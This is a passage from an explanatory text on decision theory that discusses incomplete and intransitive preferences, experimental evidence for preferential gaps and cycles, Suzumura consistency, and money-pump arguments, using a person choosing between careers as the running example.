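Putting off a decision makes most sense when the gap comes from ignorance. Suppose that one weight on meaning is correct for the person, that it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and that she would learn which by trying both kinds of work for a year. If she chooses now, her best option is law with the raise, which has an average score of (6.7 + 5.8)/2 = 6.25. If she waits, she will choose law with the raise if the weight is 0.4 and the clarinet if it is 0.6, for an average score of (6.7 + 6.6)/2 = 6.65. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the year of trying both lowers her score by less than 0.4 points.

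If she will learn nothing, waiting has no such benefit. Whichever career she eventually takes, she could have taken it earlier and avoided what she lost by waiting. She also risks never taking either. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia and found two attractive ones. He could not decide between them and left with neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. He considered leaving with neither worse than buying either one, so maximality forbids his choice.

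Georgios Gerasimou, one of the economists who ran that study, models people as routinely behaving like Schelling. They choose an option if they like it at least as much as every other option on the menu, and defer otherwise. Someone following this rule would choose law with the raise over law without it, but would put off any choice between law and the clarinet. The model may describe people well, but whether it is good advice depends on what happens during the delay.

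Further thought can sometimes help even without new facts. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people who had to choose from a series of menus became more consistent as they went, which suggests that they were working out what they wanted. The person choosing a career may therefore have a reason to wait until she has thought the matter through, even if she can learn nothing more about law or music. She no longer has that reason once further thought stops changing her view of the options.

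### Committing

Picking leaves the person with no more reason to be a clarinettist than she had before. In *Hard Choices*, Chang says that the person can create a further reason through her will. *Given* reasons come from facts outside the will, such as how secure a job is or whether it would satisfy a desire. *Will-based* reasons come from an act of the will itself. When a person's given reasons are on a par, she can put herself behind some feature of one option, such as the meaning she would find in music, and so make it a further reason to choose that option. She may then have most reason, all things considered, to take up the clarinet. Chang calls this view *hybrid voluntarism* because it recognises both sources of reasons.

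Love is the familiar model of commitment. When one person commits to another, the partner's needs and interests give her reasons that they did not give her before. A person makes this kind of commitment alone, whereas a promise requires someone else to accept it. The commitment also does not bind her future self, so she can withdraw a moment later, although by then she may have obligations from other things she has done, such as marrying.

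Chang thinks these choices help make people who they are. Of two people with the same given reasons, one may commit to the excitement of philosophy and the other to the security of law. The first then has most reason to choose philosophy, and the second has most reason to choose law. Someone else may drift into law without committing to anything about it. She also acts rationally, but her given reasons remain on a par.

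Hybrid voluntarism lets the will create reasons only where given reasons have run out, so people cannot invent reasons whenever it suits them. A person cannot justify busking by committing to it when the clarinet is available, since the clarinet is better. This confines the power to options that were already permissible, so it can do little harm. Chang criticises followers of Kant who hold that the will is the only source of practical reasons, because a will without this limit might create reasons to maim or murder.

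Chang argues that we have the power to make something a reason by willing it to be one. On this view, to commit is to will something to be a reason, which no combination of beliefs, desires, intentions and plans can explain. Willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed, much as stipulating the meaning of a word does. Chang adds that it would be very odd if some independent principle attached a reason to this activity, so the will itself must be the source. But people can presuppose things that are false, so the presupposition does not show that the power exists. A stipulation succeeds because speakers can use a word however they agree to use it, and it is much less clear that reasons work like that.

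Chang objects to Raz that wanting the pear was part of the comparison from the start. The same objection seems to apply to her own view. The meaning of a musical career was already part of the comparison, so the person who commits to meaning appears to count it twice. Chang answers by counting reasons by their source as well as their content. The same fact is one reason because of what it contributes to a good life, and another because the person has put her will behind it. Raz could have said something similar about wants, so Chang's answer depends on showing that committing, unlike wanting, is a separate source.

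Commitment is also hard to tell apart from picking. Suppose two people with the same values both become clarinettists, one because she committed to the meaning of the work and the other because he picked it and kept going. They practise for the same hours and turn down the same legal jobs. Chang would say that only the first had most reason to turn them down. But she could have withdrawn her commitment at any moment, and she would then have lost that reason. So if she has a change of heart and switches to law, she does nothing wrong by her own reasons, and neither does the picker if he switches. Commitment therefore seems unable to hold a person to a career she no longer wants.

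Ordinary given reasons explain much of what we admire in committed people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument from Hsieh that careers reward continued engagement, so someone who switches constantly misunderstands what made each career worth choosing. After two years of practice, a clarinettist has gained skills, colleagues and half-finished projects. These give her reasons to continue, even if she merely picked her career or tossed a coin between two. They do not explain why she should have started, but if both careers were permissible, she may not need an explanation.

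Some views add a second step that chooses among the options that survive the first. Anders Herlitz argues that these views violate contraction consistency, the condition called alpha above. Suppose that law means living in a small town, the clarinet a larger town, and law with the raise a big city, and that these differences don't change the ranking. The person commits to living in the smaller place whenever her given reasons do not decide. If she can choose only between law and the clarinet, she takes law. If law with the raise is also available, it rules out law without the raise, and she takes the clarinet to avoid the city. So she chooses the clarinet from the larger menu but rejects it on the smaller one. Extra conditions on how people commit might prevent this, but they would make the will less free than Chang suggests.

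### What people do when they cannot rank

Economists have tried to find out whether people have preferential gaps and, if so, how they resolve them. Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that we can infer preferences directly from choices if we assume that preferences are complete. Researchers who drop that assumption have to give their subjects some other response and show that those who use it are not merely indifferent or short of information.

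Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, let subjects pay a small amount to postpone choices between lotteries, and concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. The charge helps to rule out indifference, since an indifferent person can choose either lottery immediately and keep her money. Cettolin and Riedl object that the conclusion depends on a link between incomplete preferences and a preference for flexibility. Someone with complete preferences today might still pay to postpone a choice if she expected her tastes to change.

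Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods. Their subjects, recruited at the University of St Andrews, saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets cost about the same but differed in features and brand, so comparing them took some thought. One group had to choose from each menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each subject and asked for a final choice from it. One in four subjects won the headset they had finally chosen. Winners paid a small charge if they had deferred at that menu and a larger one if they had changed their choice.

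In the first of their two experiments, subjects could try out the headsets before the final choice, so deferring might have been a sensible way to learn more. In the second, they learned nothing new by deferring. Subjects started with £8, and deferring cost 50 pence while changing a choice cost £6. In both experiments, subjects who could defer were generally more consistent when they did choose. For most of those who deferred, Gerasimou's model, in which people defer when they have no most preferred option, explained their behaviour better than ordinary utility maximisation did. Subjects who sometimes deferred also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness than those who never did.

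The charges make indifference an unlikely explanation, because an indifferent subject could pick a headset and stick to it without paying anything. But a subject with a definite preference might also defer if she doubted that it would last. In the second experiment, deferring for 50 pence would save her money on average if she thought there was more than a one-in-twelve chance that she would later pay £6 to change her mind. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

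Cettolin and Riedl studied whether people leave a choice to chance. In the 2015 version of their work, 55 people in Maastricht made 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the colour they had named in advance. They knew the mix in one urn, which changed from choice to choice, but not the mix in the other, which stayed the same. They could choose either urn or let a fair random device choose for them. Someone who values the unknown urn at a single fixed value should be indifferent at no more than one of the known mixes, and so should use the device at most once.

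Cettolin and Riedl excluded subjects who had made plainly inferior choices at either end of the list. Of the remaining 35, 48% used the device at least twice, usually in neighbouring rows. To check that these subjects were not just careless about near-ties, Cettolin and Riedl had another 50 people make similar choices between the known urn and a certain €7.50. Of those included in the analysis, 90% used the device at most once. In a third experiment, when the unknown urn carried a higher prize, use of the device shifted towards rows where the known urn offered a better chance of winning, as a theory of gaps predicts.

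People may have another reason to use the device. A person who doesn't know the mix in an urn can protect herself by randomising, just as a toss between law and the clarinet protects against the worst weighting. She might have complete preferences and like randomising for its own sake. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, designed a further task to separate this explanation from incomplete preferences. Roughly half of participants made choices that were hard to square with standard complete preferences. Of these, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third behaved as though they liked randomising, and the rest behaved in ways that fitted both explanations. So delegating to chance is good evidence of a gap in preferences for perhaps a quarter of all participants, far fewer than the original result suggested. These gaps also came from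 ignorance about an urn, which Cettolin and Riedl did not try to exclude, so they are weaker evidence about someone who knows the facts and cannot weigh her values.

Nielsen and Rigotti come closer to that second kind of gap. In their online experiments, more than 1,300 people compared pairs of gambles on whether the word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, they could state a preference, say they were indifferent, or say they did not know. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from her rankings, used the estimates to predict her choice in a question she never saw, and paid her according to that predicted choice. They left any pair she could not rank out of the estimates, so she had a reason not to guess.

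In the main sample, 39% of subjects said at least once that they could not rank a pair, but this answer was given in only about 3% of all comparisons. Subjects who gave it at least once did so in 7% of their comparisons. These answers differed from reports of indifference in that subjects took longest over them and gave them when the two gambles were relatively far apart.

To find out how much ignorance contributed, the researchers asked subjects whether they were certain of the probability they gave to a verb. Among those who were uncertain, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were certain. When the researchers stated the probabilities outright, the share of subjects reporting a gap did not change. Most of the gaps therefore seem to come from subjects' attitudes to risk rather than from doubts about the facts. Ignorance could still play a part, since a person might have a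 definite attitude to risk and not know what it is.

The 3% figure may be too low. Nielsen and Rigotti also made subjects choose between the same gambles without the option to abstain, and 95% reversed at least one preference they had stated earlier. Reversals were most common on the pairs that other subjects found impossible to rank, which suggests that some people have gaps in their preferences that they do not notice. But people also make mistakes, and their preferences may shift over time. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) observe that subjects often choose differently when they meet the same risky problem again, and that researchers often treat this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. We cannot tell from reversals alone which of these three properties fails.

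Other researchers try to measure how wide a gap is. In one common design, subjects compare a lottery with a rising series of sure amounts and mark where they become unsure. Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that a subject receives the same reward even if the range she reports is too wide or too narrow, as long as she names the same switching point within it. Qiu (2019), in *Indecisiveness*, proposes a measure that gives people an incentive to answer truthfully, and reports an experiment that supports the underlying model. Feldman and Zhou (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, registered a design that lets subjects defer some choices in a list. The range over which they defer is used to assign each lottery a range of utilities instead of a single value.

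The rates in all these studies depend heavily on the options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, the share of subjects reporting a gap rose from 39% to 76% when the gambles became more complex and ambiguous. Careers differ in many more ways than two small gambles do, so gaps between them are probably more common, though none of these experiments measured how often people have gaps between careers. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* offers a method that could work for richer options. Subjects may select several items from a menu. If they select everything, they receive one item at random and keep their whole endowment. If they select only some items and later want one they left out, they lose money. They therefore have no reason to claim a preference they do not have, and their pattern of selections across menus shows whether they are indifferent or have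 a gap.

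## Intransitive choices and preference cycles

When someone's choices are inconsistent, her ranking may be incomplete or intransitive. People call several patterns "intransitive", but only a cycle of strict preference can leave no option permissible under maximality.

### Choices that form a loop when preferences do not

The clarinet and the two legal careers showed that gaps are not transitive. The person's strict preferences among those three careers contain no loop, but her choices may still form one. Suppose she follows the status-quo rule and keeps the career she has unless someone offers her one she strictly prefers. As a lawyer without the raise, she turns down the clarinet but accepts the raise. As a clarinettist, she turns down law with the raise. An observer who inferred a preference from each choice would conclude that she prefers law without the raise to the clarinet, the clarinet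 to law with the raise, and law with the raise to law without it. Yet her preferences permit all three choices, and she never moves to a career she considers worse.

*Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler 2005) distinguishes a person's choices from her psychological preferences, which are her judgments about which option would be better for her. If "preference" means choice, completeness is easy to satisfy, because someone who has to choose will choose something, but there is little reason to expect transitivity. If it means a judgment about welfare, transitivity is plausible but completeness is not. The two axioms seem equally plausible only if we switch between these meanings.

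### Deciding by a majority of goods

Strict preferences themselves can form a cycle if a person prefers whichever option is better on more of the goods she cares about. Suppose she is comparing acting, nursing and bookkeeping on meaning, security and free time:

| Good | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | acting | nursing | bookkeeping |
| Security | nursing | bookkeeping | acting |
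| Free time | bookkeeping | acting | nursing |

Acting beats nursing on meaning and free time, nursing beats bookkeeping on meaning and security, and bookkeeping beats acting on security and free time. She therefore prefers acting to nursing, nursing to bookkeeping and bookkeeping to acting. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in voting, where voters take the place of goods.

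The cycle arises because the rule counts the goods on which one option is better than another, but not how much better it is on each. If she gave each career a score on each good and added the scores with fixed weights, every career would have a single total, so no cycle could arise. A cycle also couldn't arise if she accepted a range of weights and strictly preferred one career to another only when it had the higher total under every weighting.

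The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that people do have circular preferences, and that we should expect them when people judge by many criteria. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. One partner was very intelligent, plain and well off. Another was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students made choices that formed a cycle, and all 17 cycles ran in the direction we would expect if the students preferred whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria.

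The other 45 students gave transitive answers, so most of them cannot have been counting criteria. The students compared each pair only once, so some of the cycles may be due to a mistake or a near-tie.

### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce preference cycles that people would repeat. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) begins with an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer chooses the applicant with the higher score if two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, and the more experienced applicant otherwise. If each applicant in a list scores slightly higher and has less experience than the one before, and the last scores more than 3 points above the first, the employer prefers each applicant to the next but prefers the last to the first. Tversky called this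 rule a *lexicographic semiorder*.

To test whether people choose like this, he used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to choose the gamble with the better chance of winning when the probabilities were far apart.

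He first tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, with others mixed in to make it harder to remember earlier choices. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

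Tversky tested for *weak stochastic transitivity*, which requires that a person who chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, also chooses x over z at least half the time. He counted May's study among several that had found no significant violation. Six of his own eight participants violated it, five of them significantly by his test. When he interviewed them, they were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

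In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of the students and designed new profiles for each, based on the differences in ability that the student seemed to ignore. About 31% of their choices among three applicants formed a cycle, compared with the 20% Tversky would have expected if their underlying preferences were transitive. When one student saw his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule that would produce them, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

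The same rule can produce a cycle among the careers. Suppose the person prefers the more meaningful of two careers when they differ in security by 3 points or less, and the more secure one when they differ by more. She prefers the clarinet to music teaching, because they differ in security by only 2.6 points, and music teaching to law with the raise, because they differ by 2.9. But she prefers law with the raise to the clarinet, because they differ by 5.5.

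She could reach the same cycle without ignoring anything. Suppose she counts a lead in meaning at its full size, but a lead in security as its square divided by 4, because large drops in security worry her disproportionately. She prefers the clarinet to music teaching because its lead of 2.5 in meaning outweighs a security deficit that counts as 1.69. She prefers music teaching to law with the raise because its lead of 2.5 in meaning outweighs a deficit that counts as 2.10. But she prefers law with the raise to the clarinet, because the clarinet's lead of 5 in meaning does not outweigh a deficit that counts as 7.56. Tversky proved that when people compare options this way on three or more goods, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if differences in each good count in proportion to their size.

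### Cycles or changing rankings?

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical test. With a corrected test, only one of the eight participants violated his standard significantly.

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to the standard itself. They imagine a supervisor who, given two of three possible places to meet a student, chooses the nearer. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking of the places by distance is ABC on one day, BCA on another and CAB on the third. Over a term, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her ranking is transitive every day. The three rankings are the same as in the example of acting, nursing and bookkeeping, except that they come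 from different days rather than different goods.

If a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, although not always the same one, her choice probabilities must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The supervisor passes this test, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Consider someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy Tversky's standard but fail the new test, because the total is 1.1. If she ranks B above A at most 10% of the time and C above B at most 10% of the time, she can rank C above A at most 20% of the time, but she chooses C over A 30% of the time.

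When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, only one of the eight participants failed it significantly. Those who passed included the participant who so often chose gamble e over gamble a. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. Each student chose between every pair 20 times. Only one student failed the test significantly, on two of the three sets, and chance alone could produce that many failures.

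Newer analyses give more support to Tversky. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, review work by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, who used Bayesian methods and found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight participants and, for three of them, also against shifting transitive rankings. Ranyard and colleagues then analysed Tversky's data together with four replications, including the one with unscreened students. They compared a threshold model, in which people ignore small differences, with a weighing model, in which people weigh all the differences. For two-thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions, a model that implies violations of weak stochastic transitivity fitted the data well and better than its rivals. The weighing model did significantly better than the threshold model for about a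 fifth of all participants.

Shifting rankings therefore explain many of the apparent cycles, but probably not all. The gambles were designed to produce cycles, so the experiments don't show how common cycles are elsewhere. Participants also had to choose one gamble from every pair, so they couldn't report a gap in their ranking. A participant with a gap between two gambles might regularly choose the one with the larger prize, and her choices would look like a strict preference.

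### What a cycle does to the rules

When a menu consists only of careers in a cycle, maximality permits none of them. Satisficing is unaffected, because it does not compare the careers with one another. Cycles do not arise under Levi's rule, because each acceptable weight gives a transitive ranking.

Some circular choices make sense, although one response to them is to tell the person to revise her preferences. Veit's *What to make of intransitive preferences?* cites research in cognitive science and biology suggesting that violations of transitivity can be rational. A simple case uses three dice, each with three numbers that appear twice: 2, 4 and 9 on the first, 1, 6 and 8 on the second, and 3, 5 and 7 on the third. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. If a player chooses between two of these dice, her opponent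 gets the other, and the higher roll wins, then her best choices across the three pairs form a circle.

These choices need not come from a cycle of preference, though. The player wants to win, and rolling the first die against the second is a different prospect from rolling it against the third. If we describe each prospect fully, she prefers a higher chance of winning. This explanation doesn't fit the career example, because being an actor is the same life whether the person rejected nursing or bookkeeping, unless she cares about what she turned down.

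### Does rationality require transitivity?

If rationality rules out cycles but allows gaps, it may not require full transitivity. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a weaker condition in 1976. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent* when no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. In symbols, if

x₁ R x₂, x₂ R x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ R xₙ,

then it is not the case that xₙ P x₁.

This condition is stronger than acyclicity, which forbids only cycles made up entirely of strict preferences. Suppose someone prefers X to Y but is indifferent between Y and Z and between Z and X. Her preferences are acyclic but not Suzumura consistent. For complete preferences, Suzumura consistency and transitivity are equivalent. If x R y and y R z but not x R z, completeness implies z P x, which Suzumura consistency forbids.

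Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires only the weaker condition. Transitivity forces a person to compare options even when she has no adequate basis for comparing them. His example is a teacher who knows three students' abilities only within a range:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
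| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another at a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, who is worse at maths and not clearly better at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is better than the other at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their ranges overlap in both subjects. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, but Bradley thinks she may reasonably decline.

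The example is less convincing than it looks, because Bob and Carol seem to be unranked rather than tied. Suppose a fourth student, Dan, has Bob's range in maths but 76–85 in English. The teacher ranks Dan above Bob, but she must rank Dan and Carol equally, since each is still better at one subject. She then prefers Dan to Bob and ranks both equal to Carol, which violates Suzumura consistency. Leaving Bob and Carol unranked would avoid this problem, but it would also remove the original violation of transitivity.

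Unfinished rankings provide a better defence of intransitive preferences. Suppose a person prefers law with the raise to law without it, and is indifferent between law without the raise and accountancy, but has not yet compared law with the raise to accountancy. Her preferences are not transitive, but she has done nothing wrong so far. Suzumura proved that preferences satisfy his condition exactly when some complete and transitive ranking preserves all their strict preferences and indifferences. Hers satisfy it, because she can complete them by ranking law with the raise above accountancy. This defence is much weaker if she has finished thinking and *denies* that law with the raise is better than accountancy, because she then refuses to let one of two equally preferred options replace the other in a comparison.

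Suzumura consistency also supports the small-improvement argument. Raleigh objected that the argument needs a prior reason to keep transitivity. But in the complete preferences he describes, the clarinet is tied with both legal careers, although the person prefers one of them to the other. These preferences form a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. Suzumura consistency is therefore enough to show that her ranking has a gap somewhere, though not that the gap is between law and the clarinet.

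### Strong maximality

Bradley pairs Suzumura consistency with a rule he calls *strong maximality*. It permits an option when nothing on the menu is strictly preferred to it, or to any option that a chain of indifferences on the menu connects to it. A person can apply it by elimination:

1. Remove every option that another option beats.
2. Remove every remaining option that she regards as equally preferred to one she has removed.
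3. Repeat the second step until nothing more drops out.

Strong maximality differs from ordinary maximality when the person with the unfinished ranking chooses among law, law with the raise and accountancy. She prefers nothing to accountancy or to law with the raise, so ordinary maximality permits both. Strong maximality removes law, because law with the raise is better, and then removes accountancy, because she is indifferent between it and law, which leaves only law with the raise. Bradley argues that if two options are equally preferred, either both or neither should be permissible. The two rules agree whenever preferences are transitive, as they are among the original five careers.

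Bradley proves that, when the number of options is finite, strong maximality permits something on every menu if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. Consistency is necessary because strong maximality permits nothing on a menu whose options form a forbidden cycle. The last option beats the first, which removes the first. The first is at least as preferred as the second, so either it beats the second or the two are equally preferred, and the second is removed in both cases. The same reasoning removes the third option and eventually all the others.

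To see why consistency is sufficient, we can sort the options into groups connected by indifference. The rule permits a whole group unless some option beats one of its members. If the rule excluded every group, we could move from any group to one containing an option that beats one of its members, and repeat. Because the menu is finite, we would eventually return to an earlier group. The strict preferences between groups and the indifferences within them would then form a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids.

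Oddly, the rule lets an option the person will not choose affect which others are permissible. If only law with the raise and accountancy are available, she may choose either. Adding law without the raise, which she will not choose, makes accountancy impermissible. Yet she already knew how she ranked law without the raise against each of the other two. If that is a good reason to reject accountancy, it was equally good before law without the raise became available, and she should conclude that law with the raise is better than accountancy. Bradley anticipates the complaint that his rule covertly reintroduces transitivity, and offers the elimination procedure as a more natural way to understand it. But the procedure permits the same options, so it doesn't remove the difficulty.

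### Choosing inside a cycle

Strong maximality, like ordinary maximality, permits nothing when all the options are in a cycle of strict preference. The *top-cycle rule* still permits options in this case. One option *reaches* another if a chain of weak preferences on the menu leads from the first to the second. The rule permits an option if that option reaches every option that reaches it.

Acting, nursing and bookkeeping all reach one another, so the rule permits all three. Suppose the menu also includes unemployment, which is worse than each of them. The rule excludes unemployment because the three careers reach it and it reaches none of them. The rule always permits at least one option on a finite menu. When preferences are Suzumura consistent, it permits the same options as strong maximality, so a person could use it instead without knowing whether her preferences contain a cycle.

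However, the rule can permit an option when a plainly better one is available. Suppose the menu also includes a second bookkeeping job, slightly worse than the first in meaning, security and free time. It is still better than acting for security and free time, so it reaches acting. Acting reaches nursing, and nursing reaches the better bookkeeping job. The worse job therefore reaches everything that reaches it, so the rule permits the person to take it even though the first bookkeeping job is better in every way.

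She can avoid this result by first removing any option that is worse than another on every good. But the top-cycle rule uses only her preferences, which do not distinguish the choice between the two bookkeeping jobs from the choice between acting and nursing. To apply the extra step, she has to look again at the goods themselves. She may then also notice how far each career leads on each good, which her count of goods ignored, and the cycle may disappear.

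## The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences

A trader can profit from a person whose strict preferences form a cycle. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described how in 1955, and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a version of their example. A dean offers a man a full professorship at $5,000. The man prefers this to an associate professorship at $5,500, which he prefers to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays so much more. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange, first from the full professorship to the assistant one, then to the associate one, and then back to the full one. The man now has his original offer and is $60 poorer. Such a series of trades is called a *money pump*. His preferences permit every trade, yet he ends up with less than he could have kept.

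If the man knew all three offers in advance, he could use *backward induction*, which means predicting his choice at the last step and taking it into account at earlier ones. He would see that the second trade leads back to the full professorship with less money, so he would stop after the first, with the assistant professorship, which he prefers to his original offer.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that also works on people who look ahead. Consider the person who judges careers by a majority of goods, and so prefers acting to nursing, nursing to bookkeeping and bookkeeping to acting. She is an actor and knows that she will receive up to three offers, ending with the first one she accepts:

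1. the same acting job at slightly lower pay
2. nursing
3. bookkeeping

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers bookkeeping to acting. The second offer is therefore a choice between nursing and bookkeeping, and she would take nursing. That makes the first offer a choice between the slightly worse acting job and nursing, so she takes the worse acting job. She could have kept her old pay by refusing all three offers.

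Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have disputed both the classic argument's step from cyclic preferences to exploitation and its step from exploitation to irrationality. Even if both steps are sound, they rule out only cycles of strict preference and do not establish transitivity. An argument against a ranking that has gaps but no cycles needs a different money pump.

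### A pump for gaps

The pump for gaps needs only three of the five careers: law with the raise (L+), the clarinet (C) and law without the raise (L). The person starts with L+. A trader offers her C for it, and she may accept because she has a gap between the two. The trader then offers her L for C, and she may accept for the same reason. If she makes both trades, she loses the raise and gains nothing in return. Chang described a pump of this form in 1997. Gustafsson calls L a *souring* of L+, an option just like L+ but worse in one respect the person cares about.

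Her preferences permit this loss but do not require it, because they also allow her to refuse L at the second step. She would then be a clarinettist, which she does not consider worse than being a lawyer with the raise. Gustafsson calls a pump *forcing* when rationality requires the victim to go along at every step, as it does in the actor's case but not in this one.

The distinction matters because of the principle that links exploitation to irrational preferences. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would *force* a person to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation. Otherwise, a person's rationality would depend on whether she happened to meet a trader who could exploit her. So it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such traders. But the principle doesn't show that preferences are irrational if they merely allow a person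 to make a mistake.

The pump works because a preferential gap between two options can remain when one of them is made slightly better or worse. Someone who prefers L+ to L and is indifferent between L+ and C would prefer C to L, so she would refuse the second trade. Gustafsson observes that if we merely relabelled all the ties in someone's complete preferences as gaps, she would be no easier to exploit.

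### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson tries to turn the harmless pump into a forcing one. He first argues that the person must refuse the trade from L+ to C, even if she would refuse the next trade as well. This stage has four premises:

- *Single sourings.* Someone who knows in advance what the offers will be violates a requirement of rationality if she trades L+ for C and then C for L.
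- *Rational decomposition.* If a sequence of choices is irrational, but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
- *Decision-tree separability.* Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach, and not on options she has already passed up.
- *Future-choice independence.* Whether a choice is rational now does not depend on what she will in fact do later, although it may depend on what she expects to do.

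Suppose her preferences are rational and she makes both trades. The first premise implies that the sequence is irrational, and the second implies that one of the trades is. By separability, the second trade is not the irrational one, because only C and L remain by then and she prefers neither. So the first trade is irrational. By the last premise, it would have been just as irrational if she had then refused L. The result is a *precaution rule*, under which it is irrational for an agent to give up an option for a later choice between a souring of that option and something she does not prefer to the souring.

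Someone who follows this rule keeps L+ and escapes the first pump. Gustafsson then uses the rule against her. His tree needs two more options, which here can be law with half the raise (security score 8.25) and the clarinet at slightly lower pay (security score 2.8). All three versions of law still have a gap with both versions of the clarinet. She has L+ and knows that the following offers are coming. Accepting any of them ends the sequence.

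| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | law with half the raise | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | law without the raise | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | the clarinet | she gets offer 4 |
| 4 | the clarinet at lower pay | she keeps law with the full raise |

She reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At offer 4 she has a gap between the options, so she might choose either.
- At offer 3, declining could leave her with the clarinet at lower pay, which is worse than the clarinet she can have now. It could not lead to anything she prefers to the clarinet. The precaution rule requires her to accept.
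- At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between law without the raise and the clarinet. She has a gap again and might choose either.
- At offer 1, declining could leave her with law without the raise, which is worse than law with half of it. Since she would take the clarinet at offer 3, declining could not lead to anything she prefers to law with half the raise. The precaution rule requires her to accept.

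She ends up with half the raise, although she could have kept all of it by declining every offer. If her gaps would remain after many small losses of money, a trader could repeat the scheme and make her pay a large sum at the start.

Gustafsson also needs to assume that at least one side of a gap can get slightly worse without closing it, which he treats as a stipulation, and that if one side can, so can the other. The range of weights satisfies both assumptions. If law ranks higher at one end of the range and the clarinet ranks higher at the other, making either career worse by a small enough amount changes neither ranking.

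Backward induction often faces the objection that a person who has already chosen irrationally can't be trusted to choose rationally afterwards. Gustafsson avoids this objection with a series of proofs by contradiction. Suppose the person could reach all four offers without an irrational choice. She would then reason as above at offer 3, and declining it would be irrational. She therefore could not reach offer 4 without an irrational choice, which contradicts the assumption. Repeating the argument for successively shorter sequences shows that declining offer 1 is irrational.

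Completeness may also seem to require more preferences than anyone could have, since there are infinitely many pairs of options. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Similarly, a pocket calculator does not store every sum in advance but has a procedure for working out any sum it is given. This reply answers the worry about limited minds, but it does not help someone who has compared law with the clarinet and still ranks neither first.

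### Where a defender of gaps can resist

In the four-offer pump, the person knows from the start that she can keep L+ by declining all four offers, and that nobody will force her to take the clarinet at lower pay at the last offer. Under the precaution rule, she must still treat her own later choice as a danger. That is sensible for someone who decides such cases on a whim, but it is less clear why the rule should apply to someone who has decided in advance how she will choose.

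Gustafsson discusses a person who is certain that she will follow a tie-breaking rule favouring C over L, and who therefore seems able to trade L+ for C safely. He replies that none of his premises is about what she expects to do, so her certainty makes them no less plausible. But he concedes that the argument would fail if abandoning the rule at the second step were irrational. Such irrationality would contradict separability, because the options still open to her would not explain why she must refuse L.

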